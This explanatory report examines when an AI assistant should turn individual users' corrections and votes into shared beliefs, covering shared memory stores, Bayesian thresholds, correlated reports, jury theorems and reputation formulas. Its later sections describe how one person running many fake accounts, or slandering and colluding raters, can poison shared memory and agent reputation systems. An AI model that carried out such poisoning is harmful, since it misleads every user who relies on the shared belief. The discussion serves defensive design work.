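# When an AI assistant should turn what individual users say into beliefs it applies to everyone

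## How an assistant comes to learn from many users

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions and carries out tasks for a very large number of people. Those people also correct its answers, explain how they like their work done, and rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some of this feedback would help other users, and some of it is wrong, out of date or true only of the person who gave it. Suppose the assistant tells a user a museum's opening hours, and the user replies that the museum is now closed on Mondays. If a stranger later asks whether the museum is open on Monday, should the assistant repeat what the first user said?

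If the earlier user had just found the museum locked, the published hours are out of date, and a second person will make the same wasted trip unless the assistant passes on the report. But the user may have misread a holiday notice, confused two museums, or work for a rival museum. The assistant has only one sentence to go on and usually can't tell which of these is true.

In this report, *testimony* is whatever a user tells the assistant, including corrections and votes on its answers. A *shared belief* is a claim or behaviour that the assistant learns from one or more users and applies to others, and *promotion* is the step that turns one user's testimony into a shared belief. The *scope* of a claim is the set of people and situations for which it holds (such as every Monday, or only Mondays in winter). *Provenance* is the record of who said something, when, and on what basis.

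### Three routes from one user to another

One way an assistant can learn from many users is through training, which changes the model itself. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models' responses. Developers can also turn users' votes into a reward signal, a score that makes some answers more likely in training and others less. For personal accounts, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may use both chats and remembered details to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. A remark about a museum used in training might never affect what the model says. If it did, the effect would appear only in a later version, and nobody could then look up the remark in the model and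 delete it. Some information about who said what is also lost. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which protects the user but presumably leaves reviewers unable to tell ten corrections by ten people from ten corrections by one.

A shared memory store works faster and more visibly. It is a collection of notes, usually in plain text, that the assistants of several users read before they answer. In the workplace chat service Slack, for example, a user can tell Claude that a channel's reports go out as tables. Claude saves the instruction to the channel's memory, and according to Anthropic, it then applies to everyone's threads in that channel. People can read and correct such a note, but they can't always tell how sure the original speaker was, because the assistant often rewrites what users say as it saves it. "I think they're shut on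 Mondays now" might become "Closed Mondays". *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summarizer acting entirely within its permissions can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact.

On the remaining route, a ranking computed from many users' behaviour or ratings decides what an assistant recommends or reads first, and the assistant need not see anything those users wrote. The familiar example is collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the ratings or behaviour of others. Some Gemini answers are based on Google Search results, so anything that affects the order of those results can also affect the answers. If enough visitors gave a Monday trip bad ratings, the museum would move down the list of Monday suggestions even if nobody had written that it was closed.

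A ranking can limit how much any one person moves it, and the arithmetic is easy to follow in Cairn, a system that Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built so that AI agents could rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn keeps two totals for each entity, α for good experience and β for bad, both starting at 1. A rating s between 0 and 1, with weight w for the strength of the evidence, adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. The published score is a blend:

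score = c · α/(α + β) + (1 − c) · ½, where c = n/(n + 3)

Here n is the amount of evidence so far. An entity that nobody has rated scores 0.5. One rating of zero at full weight brings the average down to 1/3, but c is then only 1/4, so the score falls only to 0.458. Ten such ratings arriving together would bring it to about 0.18. Ratings lose half their weight every three days. Unless someone designs in a similar gradation, a memory note such as the sentence about Mondays is either stored or not.

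### Personal and shared memory in late 2026

Personal memory differs from all three routes because it keeps what one person said for that person's own later conversations. The makers of the main assistants describe it as separate from other users. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* rules out transferring memories to another user, even within one company's workspace. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a memory that each user manages, with a separate space for each project. Microsoft does not share the data behind a user's personalization in Microsoft 365 Copilot with other users, and Google lets each Gemini user manage what the assistant remembers about them. These descriptions cover the intended design, and none of them measures how well the separation holds. If they are accurate, the stranger will not hear about the museum through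 personal memory. Information passes between strangers mainly through training and rankings.

Shared stores exist within groups whose members have a project, chat channel or codebase in common. ChatGPT's shared projects, for example, can have up to 100 members. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on any member's chats inside the project but has no access to what it remembers about each member elsewhere. For personal accounts, OpenAI may train on a shared project only if the owner and every contributor have opted in. The agents that companies build in ChatGPT keep a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says the ChatGPT and Slack memories never mix.

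GitHub and Anthropic have both reduced how much their assistants share between users since launch. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, at first had only a shared memory for each repository, the store that holds a project's code. In May 2026 it gained a personal memory, so that preferences could follow a user "without affecting other users in the same repository" (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*, 2026). Eleven days later, GitHub changed the prompt that asks permission to save, which now states whether one person or all contributors will see the entry (GitHub, 2026). According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, anything Claude learned in a public Slack channel was automatically available across the whole workspace. In the newer version, a channel's notes stay in that channel, and Claude keeps separate workspace notes for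 conventions that apply everywhere.

Spotter, an assistant for questions about a company's data, has a personal memory for each user and a shared memory that applies to everyone who queries the same set of data. ThoughtSpot's *Add memory from conversations* gives the example of a user who asks for results in a table and, in the same message, defines which logged event counts as adoption of a product. Spotter saves the preference for a table to personal memory and the definition to shared memory. Any user can write to personal memory once an administrator has turned it on, but only people with a specific permission can write to shared memory. Spotter saves a memory only when a user teaches it something explicitly, as in "No, Sets usage = cohort-save event", and not when the user just says "this looks off".

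In August 2026, the Chinese company Tencent released a beta of Team Memory, a memory store shared by a team's AI agents. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, found careful rules about who may read an entry but none about what happens when an entry is wrong.

| Shared store | Who can add to it | Who is affected | Guard against wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
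| Channel notes in Anthropic's Claude for Slack | Anyone in the channel | Everyone in the channel | Anyone in the channel can correct or remove an entry |
| Repository facts in GitHub's Copilot | Copilot, when working for users with write access to the code | Everyone using Copilot's memory in that repository | Copilot checks each fact against the code before use; unused facts expire after 28 days |
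| Shared memory in ThoughtSpot's Spotter | Users with permission to manage memory or edit the data model, and administrators | Everyone querying that data model | Spotter confirms what it saved, and asks when imported material conflicts with existing memory |
| Tencent's Team Memory, as Kerner describes it | Owners who choose to share an entry, which is private by default | The team, or selected people and agents | Review of procedures before sharing; no documented way to correct a fact already in use |

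These rules rely on the speaker's role, a check against the code, or colleagues noticing a mistake, not on how many people agree. That is reasonable in a team of twelve, but an assistant with millions of users who have never met has much less to rely on.

### Four kinds of testimony

Spotter could split that message in two because the halves held different kinds of information. A user can tell an assistant a fact about the world, a fact about themselves, a preference, or a way of doing a task, and a rule that suits one of these will do damage when applied to another.

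A museum's opening hours are the same for everyone, so a user's report that it is closed on Mondays is a natural candidate for a belief the assistant applies to all users. Whether the assistant adopts it should depend on the evidence: how the user knows, whether anyone else has noticed independently, and whether the claim is easy to check. Copilot stores each fact about a repository with a pointer to the code that supports it, so it can check the code again before relying on the fact. The nearest equivalent for the museum is its website, which may itself be out of date. The assistant should also record the date of the claim, since hours can change back.

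An assistant can accept a fact about the speaker on a single statement, because few people know better, but it should never apply that fact to everyone, because it would be false of the next person. One of ThoughtSpot's examples of personal memory is "My renewal target is 95%, not the team's 85%." Such facts go wrong mostly by becoming outdated. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports OpenAI's example of a user planning a July trip to Singapore. Once the trip is over, ChatGPT's updated memory rewrites the note in the past tense.

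A preference, such as wanting tables instead of charts, is hard to call false, but one person's preference is weak evidence of what anyone else wants. Many people's preferences together can justify a default if users who differ can change it. Whether a default is justified also depends on how many people want it and who is worse off under it. A shared memory store can apply one person's preference to everyone who uses it without checking any of this. When one member of a Slack channel tells Claude that reports go out as tables, the others get tables, whether or not anyone asked them.

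Procedures resemble facts in that they can be tested, but they tend to work only under particular conditions. Chard and colleagues argue that records of an agent's own work may transfer poorly because they are specific to the task, whereas observations about a shared resource transfer well because they describe the resource rather than whoever used it. Knowing that a database times out on large queries will probably help a stranger, while advice to split the query by region first will help only if the stranger's data has regions. It is therefore sensible to try a procedure on other people's tasks before promoting it, and to store the conditions along with the steps. Tencent's practice of reviewing procedures before a team shares them is a partial safeguard.

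An assistant often can't tell from the wording whether a statement applies to everyone or only to the user who made it. In Spotter, a sentence beginning with "Always" may set a rule for everyone who uses the data or only record that one analyst likes tables. "Don't go to that museum on a Monday" could be about opening hours or about school parties.

### Two errors and who pays for them

An assistant can err by sharing a claim that is false or only locally true, or by withholding one that is true and general. If a wrong fact stays in one user's personal memory, only that user has the trouble of correcting it. Once the fact is shared, everyone who asks before someone fixes it gets the wrong answer, so the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who ask. If forty people ask about Monday, one user's careless sentence could spoil up to forty plans.

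Withholding a correct report also does more harm as the audience grows. If the museum really has changed its hours, the same forty people each find out at the door. Chard and colleagues make this complaint about present-day agents, which have to relearn separately which services are unreliable, and this burdens both the individual agents and the whole community. A large audience is therefore a reason to check a report, but not in itself a reason to withhold it, because a phone call to the museum takes the same effort whether forty people or forty thousand are going to ask.

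A false shared belief can be harder to correct than a missing one, and this is the deciding reason not to promote claims hastily. Austin Green, a practitioner quoted by Kerner, observes that a stale entry in shared memory reaches people who never saw the session that produced it and so cannot judge how much to trust it. Some false beliefs also stop people from collecting the evidence against them. If the assistant wrongly tells everyone that a museum is open on Mondays, the first visitor to find it locked will probably complain, but if it wrongly tells everyone that the museum is closed, nobody goes and nobody discovers the mistake. Chard and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation of agents that rated one another. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified the bad ones perfectly. When they refused to deal with any partner below a set score and level of confidence, new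 ratings of those partners stopped coming in, and detection fell to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

If an assistant holds back a true report that a shop has closed, it gets another chance to learn this each time a new user finds the door locked and mentions it. That favours waiting a little, at least where the worst that can happen is a wasted trip. With a product recall or a closed mountain pass, the next report may come only after someone else has been hurt.

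### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can partly answer how long an assistant should wait before applying what users say to everyone, and what it should wait for. Probability theory gives exact answers to questions such as how many reports should outweigh a published timetable, provided reporters behave as its assumptions require. Proofs and simulations can add known numbers of liars and false accounts, though simulated liars use only the tactics their programmers thought of. Experiments with people and with language models can identify causes, because the researcher usually knows the truth and can change one thing at a time, but the groups are often small and the tasks invented. Company reports on training from user votes cover real products at full scale, but the company decides what to publish. Field data from recommender systems, rating sites and Community Notes, the programme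 on the social network X in which users write and rate corrections to posts, record what people did for their own reasons, though those reasons are often hard to recover afterwards. Surveys of what people want from an assistant are useful for setting defaults, but they can't establish facts such as whether a museum is open.

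## What theory says about how many reports are enough

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, fixes how far each user's report should move the assistant. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio: the probability of getting that report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. For n reports,

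posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

The prior odds are the odds before any reports, and L₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first report. Multiplying the prior odds by each report's likelihood ratio works only if the reports are independent, meaning that they do not copy one another or rest on the same source.

### Three visitors to the museum

Suppose published opening hours are wrong about any given day 2% of the time. The odds that the museum is really closed on Mondays then start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Suppose also that a user is ten times as likely to report a Monday closure if the museum is closed that day as if it is open. The first report raises the odds to 10 to 49, a probability of 17%. The second raises them to 100 to 49, or 67%, and the third to 1,000 to 49, or 95%. The assistant should therefore still believe the published hours after one report, but by the third it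 should believe that the museum is closed on Mondays.

Both figures are invented, and the ratio of 10 would be harder to determine in practice. A developer could estimate it from old corrections that someone later checked, by comparing how often users reported a closure at places that had closed and at places that hadn't. The ratio should also vary with the report, going above 10 for a photograph of a new sign with the opening hours and below 10 for "I think they're shut on Mondays now". If an assistant saves that remark as "Closed Mondays", it loses the user's uncertainty, which it needs to choose a ratio.

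Users who report nothing also provide evidence. Suppose 1% of the people who ask about Monday come back to report a closure when the museum is closed, and 0.1% do so by mistake when it is open. The ratio for a report is still 10, but each person who asks and stays silent lowers the odds of a Monday closure by about 0.9%. If forty people asked and three reported a closure, the silence lowers the probability only from 95% to 94%. If about 770 asked, the silence cancels out the three reports and returns the probability to 2%. Among 4,000 people, about four would report a closure by mistake even if the museum opened every Monday.

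A fixed quorum is a set number of separate endorsements that a claim needs before the assistant applies it to everyone. The larger the audience, the more easily a false claim reaches the quorum by accident. An assistant with millions of users therefore needs to know how many people could have made a report, as well as how many did.

### What a mistake costs

A probability of 95% is not by itself a reason to promote a claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of promoting it if it is false, and M the cost of withholding it if it is true. Promotion has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and withholding has an expected cost of pM. Promotion is cheaper when

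p/(1 − p) > F/M

The assistant should promote a claim to a general belief only if the odds that it is true exceed the harm of promoting a false claim divided by the harm of failing to promote a true one. The size of the audience doesn't affect this threshold if it multiplies both harms equally.

A false belief that a place has closed keeps away the people who would notice the mistake. Suppose it would therefore last twenty weeks, while a missed closure would last only one. The false belief would then do about 20 times as much harm, so the assistant should accept a closure only when the odds that it is real are at least 20 to 1. Three reports give odds of 20.4 to 1, which is barely enough. If the assistant also counts the 37 people out of forty who reported nothing, the odds drop to 14.6 to 1 and it should wait for a fourth report.

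The same arithmetic gives the number of independent reports needed for other costs and other qualities of report, with the prior probability still at 2%:

| Likelihood ratio of each report | Both mistakes cost the same | False promotion costs 20 times as much | False promotion costs 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The number of reports needed is small, even in the last column. Each report multiplies the odds, so making a false promotion fifty times as harmful adds only two reports of the better kind. A developer who wants hundreds of reports before changing an answer must believe that each one is very weak evidence, or that the reports are not independent.

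Besides promoting or withholding a claim, the assistant can check it. After two reports of the museum's closure, it would withhold the claim despite thinking it 67% likely to be true, so the expected loss from withholding is 0.67M. A phone call that settled the matter would be worth making if the call itself involved a smaller loss than that.

### Reports that share a source

If the second and third visitors only repeat what the first one told them, their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 17%. Users can also make the same mistake without talking to each other. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a museum open on Mondays has a misleading notice on its door, and that visitors who read it report a closure as often as visitors to a museum that really is closed. The prior probability is 2% for a real closure and about 1% for an open museum with a misleading notice.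 Many reports can rule out ordinary individual mistakes, but they can't distinguish a real closure from a misleading notice, so the probability of a real closure never rises above about 67%, however many visitors write in.

Courts have the same difficulty. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually all see one body of evidence, rather than each observing guilt or innocence independently. If that evidence is misleading, it misleads all of them.

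Most reports are neither perfect copies nor fully independent. Statisticians describe the cases in between with the effective sample size, the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n measurements each have variance σ² and their errors are independent, their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance of an average of m independent measurements, and solving for m gives

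effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifty reports with a correlation of 0.2 carry as much information as 50/10.8, or about 4.6, independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no number of reports can carry more information than five independent ones.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated upper bounds on what a decision maker can gain by consulting several dependent sources, and called them "remarkably low". The psychometric paper *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, because each extra one adds almost nothing. It also notes that agreement between judges varies a good deal between fields, so a value of r measured in one field may be wrong for another.

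The museum's threshold required three independent reports. To meet it, the assistant needs six reports if r is 0.2 and 21 if r is 0.3. If r is 0.4, it can never have enough, because even an unlimited number of reports counts as only 2.5 independent ones. Using the effective number in Bayes' rule, as these figures do, is exact for measurements that agree and have normally distributed errors, but only a rough guide for yes-or-no reports.

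That ceiling assumes each new report is as closely correlated with the old ones as they are with each other. Suppose the fifty reports come from five coach parties of ten people, everyone in a party repeats what their guide said, and the guides are independent of one another. The average correlation over all pairs is then about 0.18, and the formula gives exactly five independent reports. Forty more passengers from the same coaches would add nothing, while one visitor who came by train would add one more independent report. An assistant that has heard the same thing from many similar users should therefore look for a different kind of source. It also needs some way to recognize which users share a source, which is hard when users are honest and harder when one person runs fifty accounts posing as strangers.

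Agreement alone is not enough to estimate r, because honest and independent users also agree when a claim is true. Estimating r requires measuring how often users are wrong together, using past cases with known answers. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined experts' forecasts of quantities whose true values were known, and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Very large errors were also common enough to make it doubtful whether averages would stabilize as experts were added. The effective sample size depends on variances, so it can be too optimistic for numerical estimates with such errors.

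### Majorities of jurors and of AI judges

When many users vote on the same answer, the assistant can follow the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet analysed this procedure in 1785 in his jury theorem, which concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each member has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, about 85% in a group of 25, and about 98% in a group of 101. With p = 0.4, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

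Votes cast by secret ballot can still fail to be independent in Condorcet's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that affect voters even if they never communicate, such as the same witness reports, the same concepts and methods, or the same noise and heat in the room. Holding these causes fixed might make the votes independent, but some circumstances mislead most people, and in those p, the probability that a voter is right, falls below one half. The more facts one holds fixed to secure independence, the less plausible it becomes that p exceeds one half in every case.

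Suppose, for example, that the circumstances are clear in 90% of cases, when each voter is right 80% of the time, and misleading in the other 10%, when each voter is right 30% of the time. Overall, one voter is right 75% of the time and a majority of three is right 83% of the time. A majority of 101 is right in practically every clear case and wrong in practically every misleading one, so it is right about 90% of the time, and adding more voters doesn't raise that figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the claim that huge groups are almost certain to be right as untenable, but the claim that larger groups do better as defensible.

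Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among AI models that vote on the quality of answers. Nine language models from seven developers answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A model counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the hundred people who had labelled the item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Nine votes were therefore worth 2.18 independent ones, and no larger panel with the same correlation could be worth more than about 2.6.

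The majority vote of the panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had kept their own error rates but made mistakes independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli also weighted the votes by each model's reliability, but the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

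Even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.67 independent votes, so the low figure is not just a result of ambiguous items, on which disagreeing with the human majority may not be an error. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three sets of questions. Kohli drew those labels at random from each item's pool, so the human figure captures the difficulty people share but not any copying between particular people. Reports from real users who had read the same forum could be worth less.

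A developer might well use several AI models to vet users' claims before promoting them. These results suggest that the models' agreement should count as roughly two confirmations, and that calling the museum would be money better spent than adding a tenth model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses the same measure of effective votes but focuses on decisions that a single vote could change. For the museum, the third report is such a vote, because the odds are 2 after two reports and the threshold is 20. One more report would not change the decision on a claim that nobody else supports, or on one that already has ten independent supporters.

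### For whom a belief should hold

Jury theorems apply only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether people like tables has a correct answer only if the question is about a particular group of people. Even a fact may hold for only some users. For example, a museum might admit school parties every day except Monday and everyone else all week. A thousand accurate, independent reports from teachers would then mislead a tourist, because more reports reduce uncertainty about a claim but can't correct a mistake about whom it applies to.

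A common statistical remedy is partial pooling, which estimates a group's value from its own data and the whole population's, with more weight on the group's own data as they grow. If the group has supplied n responses, the estimate is

w × (group's mean) + (1 − w) × (population's mean), with w = n/(n + k)

Here k is the number of responses at which the group's data count as much as the population's. Suppose 80% of all users prefer tables, but only 20% of the responses from screen-reader users favour them. With k = 10 and five responses from the group, w is 1/3 and the estimate for the group is 60%. With ten responses it is 50%, and with a hundred it is about 25%. An assistant that followed the more likely preference would give this group tables at first and stop soon after the tenth response. Cairn, the rating system for AI agents described earlier, blends its scores in the same way, with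 k = 3 and a neutral value of ½ in place of the population's mean.

The choice of k should depend on how much groups really differ. In the standard model for yes-or-no preferences, k = 10 and a population mean of 80% imply that groups' true shares have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. A group at 20% would then be extremely rare, so the formula treats its first few responses as mostly due to chance. If the standard deviation were 30 points, k would be about 0.8, and the same five responses would give an estimate of 28% instead of 60%. A developer can estimate this spread from groups that have already supplied plenty of data, instead of guessing a single k for every question.

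Partial pooling gives good estimates on average across many groups, but less accurate ones for unusual groups. If only 20% of screen-reader users want tables, the first few still get tables by default, and they may leave before the group has given enough responses to change that. The assistant should therefore use the pooled estimate only for people who haven't said what they want.

The n in the formula also has to be an effective number, which is smaller than the raw count when responses are correlated. A hundred responses from one office may show what that office likes but reveal little about screen-reader users in general. The formula can't identify the groups either, so someone has to suspect that screen readers matter before computing a separate mean for the people who use them.

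### Learning from beliefs the assistant helped to create

Once the assistant has told thousands of people that the museum is closed on Mondays, some of them will repeat it, and the assistant may count their reports as confirmation. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, since the user would have said the same whether or not the museum was closed. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop mathematically.

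In the model, each person starts with one private estimate of an unknown number. The estimates are right on average, with independent errors, and nobody receives any further evidence. The best available answer is the simple average of all the estimates. People don't compute it, however. In every round they replace their beliefs with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, and of the output of an AI system that trains on everyone's beliefs:

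a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ αⱼ pⱼ(t)

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t)

The AI's output in round t is a(t), and pᵢ(t) is person i's belief. Tᵢⱼ is the attention that person i pays to person j, αⱼ is person j's weight in the training data, and βᵢ is how much person i relies on the AI. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the AI updates. The AI mostly keeps its previous output when ρ is close to 1 and mostly follows what people believe now when ρ is close to 0. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far this consensus is from the simple average of the original estimates.

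The consensus can go wrong even without an AI if people listen mostly to members of their own group. Suppose the majority is twice the size of the minority, and two people from the same group are fifty times as likely to be connected as two people from different groups. The majority made 67% of the original estimates, so it should have 67% of the influence on the consensus, but it has about 80%. An AI could correct this if its training gave the minority enough weight.

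How much training weight is enough depends on who uses the AI. For the example at ρ = 0.5, the model's formulas give two requirements. If the majority ignores the AI, the AI is better than none only when the majority has less than 11% of the training weight. If the majority relies on it almost completely and the minority ignores it, the majority needs more than about 91%, so no training mix satisfies both requirements. At ρ = 0.99, the limits become less than 67% and more than 59%, so any majority weight between 59% and 67% helps, whichever group uses the AI more.

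Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A threshold for ρ, never below one half, separates fast updating from slow. When updating is fast, essentially no training mix is better than having no AI under every pattern of use and every level of segregation they consider, but when updating is slow, a range of mixes meets that standard.

Slow updating helps because it preserves first-hand evidence. The AI's first output is an average of people's original estimates, made before anyone had influenced anyone else, and an AI that updates slowly keeps repeating that average. One that updates quickly soon replaces it with current beliefs, which already reflect the majority's conversations and the AI's own earlier answers. The number of independent observations doesn't increase as more people come to agree.

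If the developer knows how segregated the groups are and how much each relies on the AI, some training mix improves learning however fast the AI updates. If both groups rely on the AI equally, weighting them by size is enough, because the consensus then falls between the training weights and the result without an AI. The theorem's negative result about fast updating depends on requiring one mix to work for every pattern of use, including extreme ones. The proof also assumes that segregation can range up to very high levels, more than forty to one in the example, although Acemoglu and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient, not necessary.

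The absence of new evidence matters at least as much. Real visitors try the museum's door every Monday, and an assistant that updates slowly would be late to learn that the hours had changed. An assistant that can tell first-hand reports from repetitions of its own answers can act quickly on the reports and ignore the repetitions. One that can't tell them apart can update slowly instead, but this delays some true corrections.

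The other main result compares one global AI with two local ones. There are now two subjects, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them. Each local AI trains only on the beliefs of the group that knows its subject, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the local AIs bring the consensus closer to the truth on both subjects than having no AI would. Replacing them with a global AI leaves the consensus further from the truth on at least one subject.

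In the proof, the truth on each subject is 1, the group that knows the subject starts with a belief of 1, and the other group starts at 0. The global AI uses the same training weights for both subjects, so each group has the same influence on both. If the group that knows the first subject has a share x of the influence on the consensus, the other group has 1 − x. The consensus is then x on the first subject, an error of 1 − x, and 1 − x on the second, an error of x. These errors add up to 1 whatever the training weights are, and they also add up to 1 without any AI. The local AIs have smaller errors on both subjects than there would be without any AI, so their errors add up to less than 1. The global AI must therefore do worse than the local AIs on at least one subject.

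This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that people who know nothing about a subject count as believing 0, which pulls the consensus away from the truth. If they counted as having no opinion, the errors would no longer have to add up to 1. The second is that the global AI must use the same weights for every subject. A single assistant could give more weight to people who have been to the museum when the question is about opening hours, and to people who have run the code when it is about software. It would then have the main advantage of the local AIs without being split into several systems, provided it had recorded who had first-hand knowledge of what.

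## Proofs and simulations on false accounts

Every calculation so far has treated each account as one person. In a Sybil attack, one person runs many accounts and poses as many people, so three reports of a Monday closure may all come from the same rival museum. The second and third reports then add no evidence, but the assistant can't easily tell. Much as sellers who buy fake reviews do, the attacker can word each report differently, send them on different days, and have each account ask a few harmless questions first.

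When accounts are free, requiring more of them to agree doesn't help much. Raising the quorum from three to a hundred makes an attacker open 97 more accounts, which a script can do, but honest visitors to a small museum may never send a hundred reports. The number of accounts that agree is weak evidence unless something limits how many accounts one person can have.

### Why accounts cannot vouch for one another

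Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, proved limits on what computers can learn about one another's identities through messages alone. These limits hold even when every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else, so real networks offer no better protection. Without a central authority, a participant can either test newcomers directly or accept those that existing participants vouch for.

A direct test has to require something that one computer couldn't do while posing as two, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time allowed for one. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ρ participants. If the puzzles are easy enough for the owner of an old phone to get a vote, someone who rents a thousand times the phone's computing power can get a thousand votes. If the tests take place at different times, there is no limit on the number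 of false accounts, because the attacker can reuse the same computer for each puzzle.

Vouching also fails, because if ten existing accounts are enough to admit a new one, ten attackers can admit as many false accounts as they like. If 1,000 honest participants run their tests at different times, even one attacker with the weakest computer can present one identity to ten of them, another to the next ten, and so on, and get 100 identities accepted.

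Douceur concluded that a system without a central authority can keep out false identities only under three conditions. All participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test all identities at the same time, and more participants must vouch for each identity than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur regarded these conditions as unrealistic for any large system.

The company that runs an assistant is a central authority, so it could certify that each account belongs to a different person. Giving an account to anyone with an email address doesn't do this. Requiring a phone number is better, but the company then depends on how freely phone companies hand out numbers. Douceur warned about this kind of hidden dependence on another organization's rules. For example, one storage system of the time identified its members partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed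 privacy feature for those addresses would have removed much of its protection.

### Why a better formula is not enough

A developer who leaves accounts free can't discount the false ones by giving more weight to accounts that other accounts rate highly, or by any other calculation, if the formula treats all accounts alike. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved this in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. More precisely, according to the computer scientist Traupman, a reputation system is vulnerable if renaming the accounts would leave its scores unchanged.

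An attacker could copy the entire network, creating one false account for each real one, and have the false accounts rate one another exactly as the real ones do. A formula that ignores names cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so it gives the most trusted account and its false double the same score. Giving every account the same score would avoid the problem, but the scores would be useless.

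An attack on a real system can be much smaller. Cairn, a rating system for AI agents, doesn't distinguish established raters from new ones. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, slanderers who gave every other agent a zero did almost no harm while they were a minority, because honest ratings outweighed theirs. As they approached half of all raters, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. Groups that praised their own members and slandered everyone else also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. This sudden collapse matters for an assistant because an attacker may only need to outnumber the few people who have reported on one small museum, rather than all the assistant's users.

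In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) credit Cheng and Friedman with proving that certain formulas that treat accounts unequally resist Sybil attacks. They also propose stronger requirements for networks whose members work for one another. A developer who wants to count users therefore has to favour some accounts over others, make accounts expensive, or check that each belongs to a different person.

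### What it costs to limit false accounts

A developer can favour some accounts by starting with a few it already trusts and letting trust flow outwards from them. If each link of trust between two users can carry one vote, an attacker with a thousand false accounts but only two links to honest users can deliver just two votes, because all the false accounts' votes have to pass through those two links. Traupman describes a scheme of this kind, which calculates reputation from the maximum flow through the network.

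Trust flow gives newcomers no vote until someone trusted links to them, so a new user who has just found the museum locked can't be counted. An isolated town with two links to the rest of the network gets two votes, no matter how many people live there. The developer also needs to know who trusts whom, which users may not want to share. An attacker gains another vote for each honest user who accepts a link from a false account.

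A developer can avoid collecting such a map by letting people earn influence through their record. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008) describes a method that gives raters more influence over time if their ratings prove informative. It limits the total harm from any one rater to c/n, so n false accounts together can do no more harm than c. The method gives little weight to newcomers' first reports or to people who seldom use the assistant, and the developer has to link each person's reports over months. Any recommender that withstands n false accounts must also, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each genuine rater roughly proportional to log n, so designing for a million false accounts instead of a thousand doubles the loss.

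The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* also limits the damage from each malicious user. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes, so it could protect both people who want tables and people who don't, without requiring them to agree on a default first. But if the limit applies to each account, someone with fifty accounts may do fifty times as much damage.

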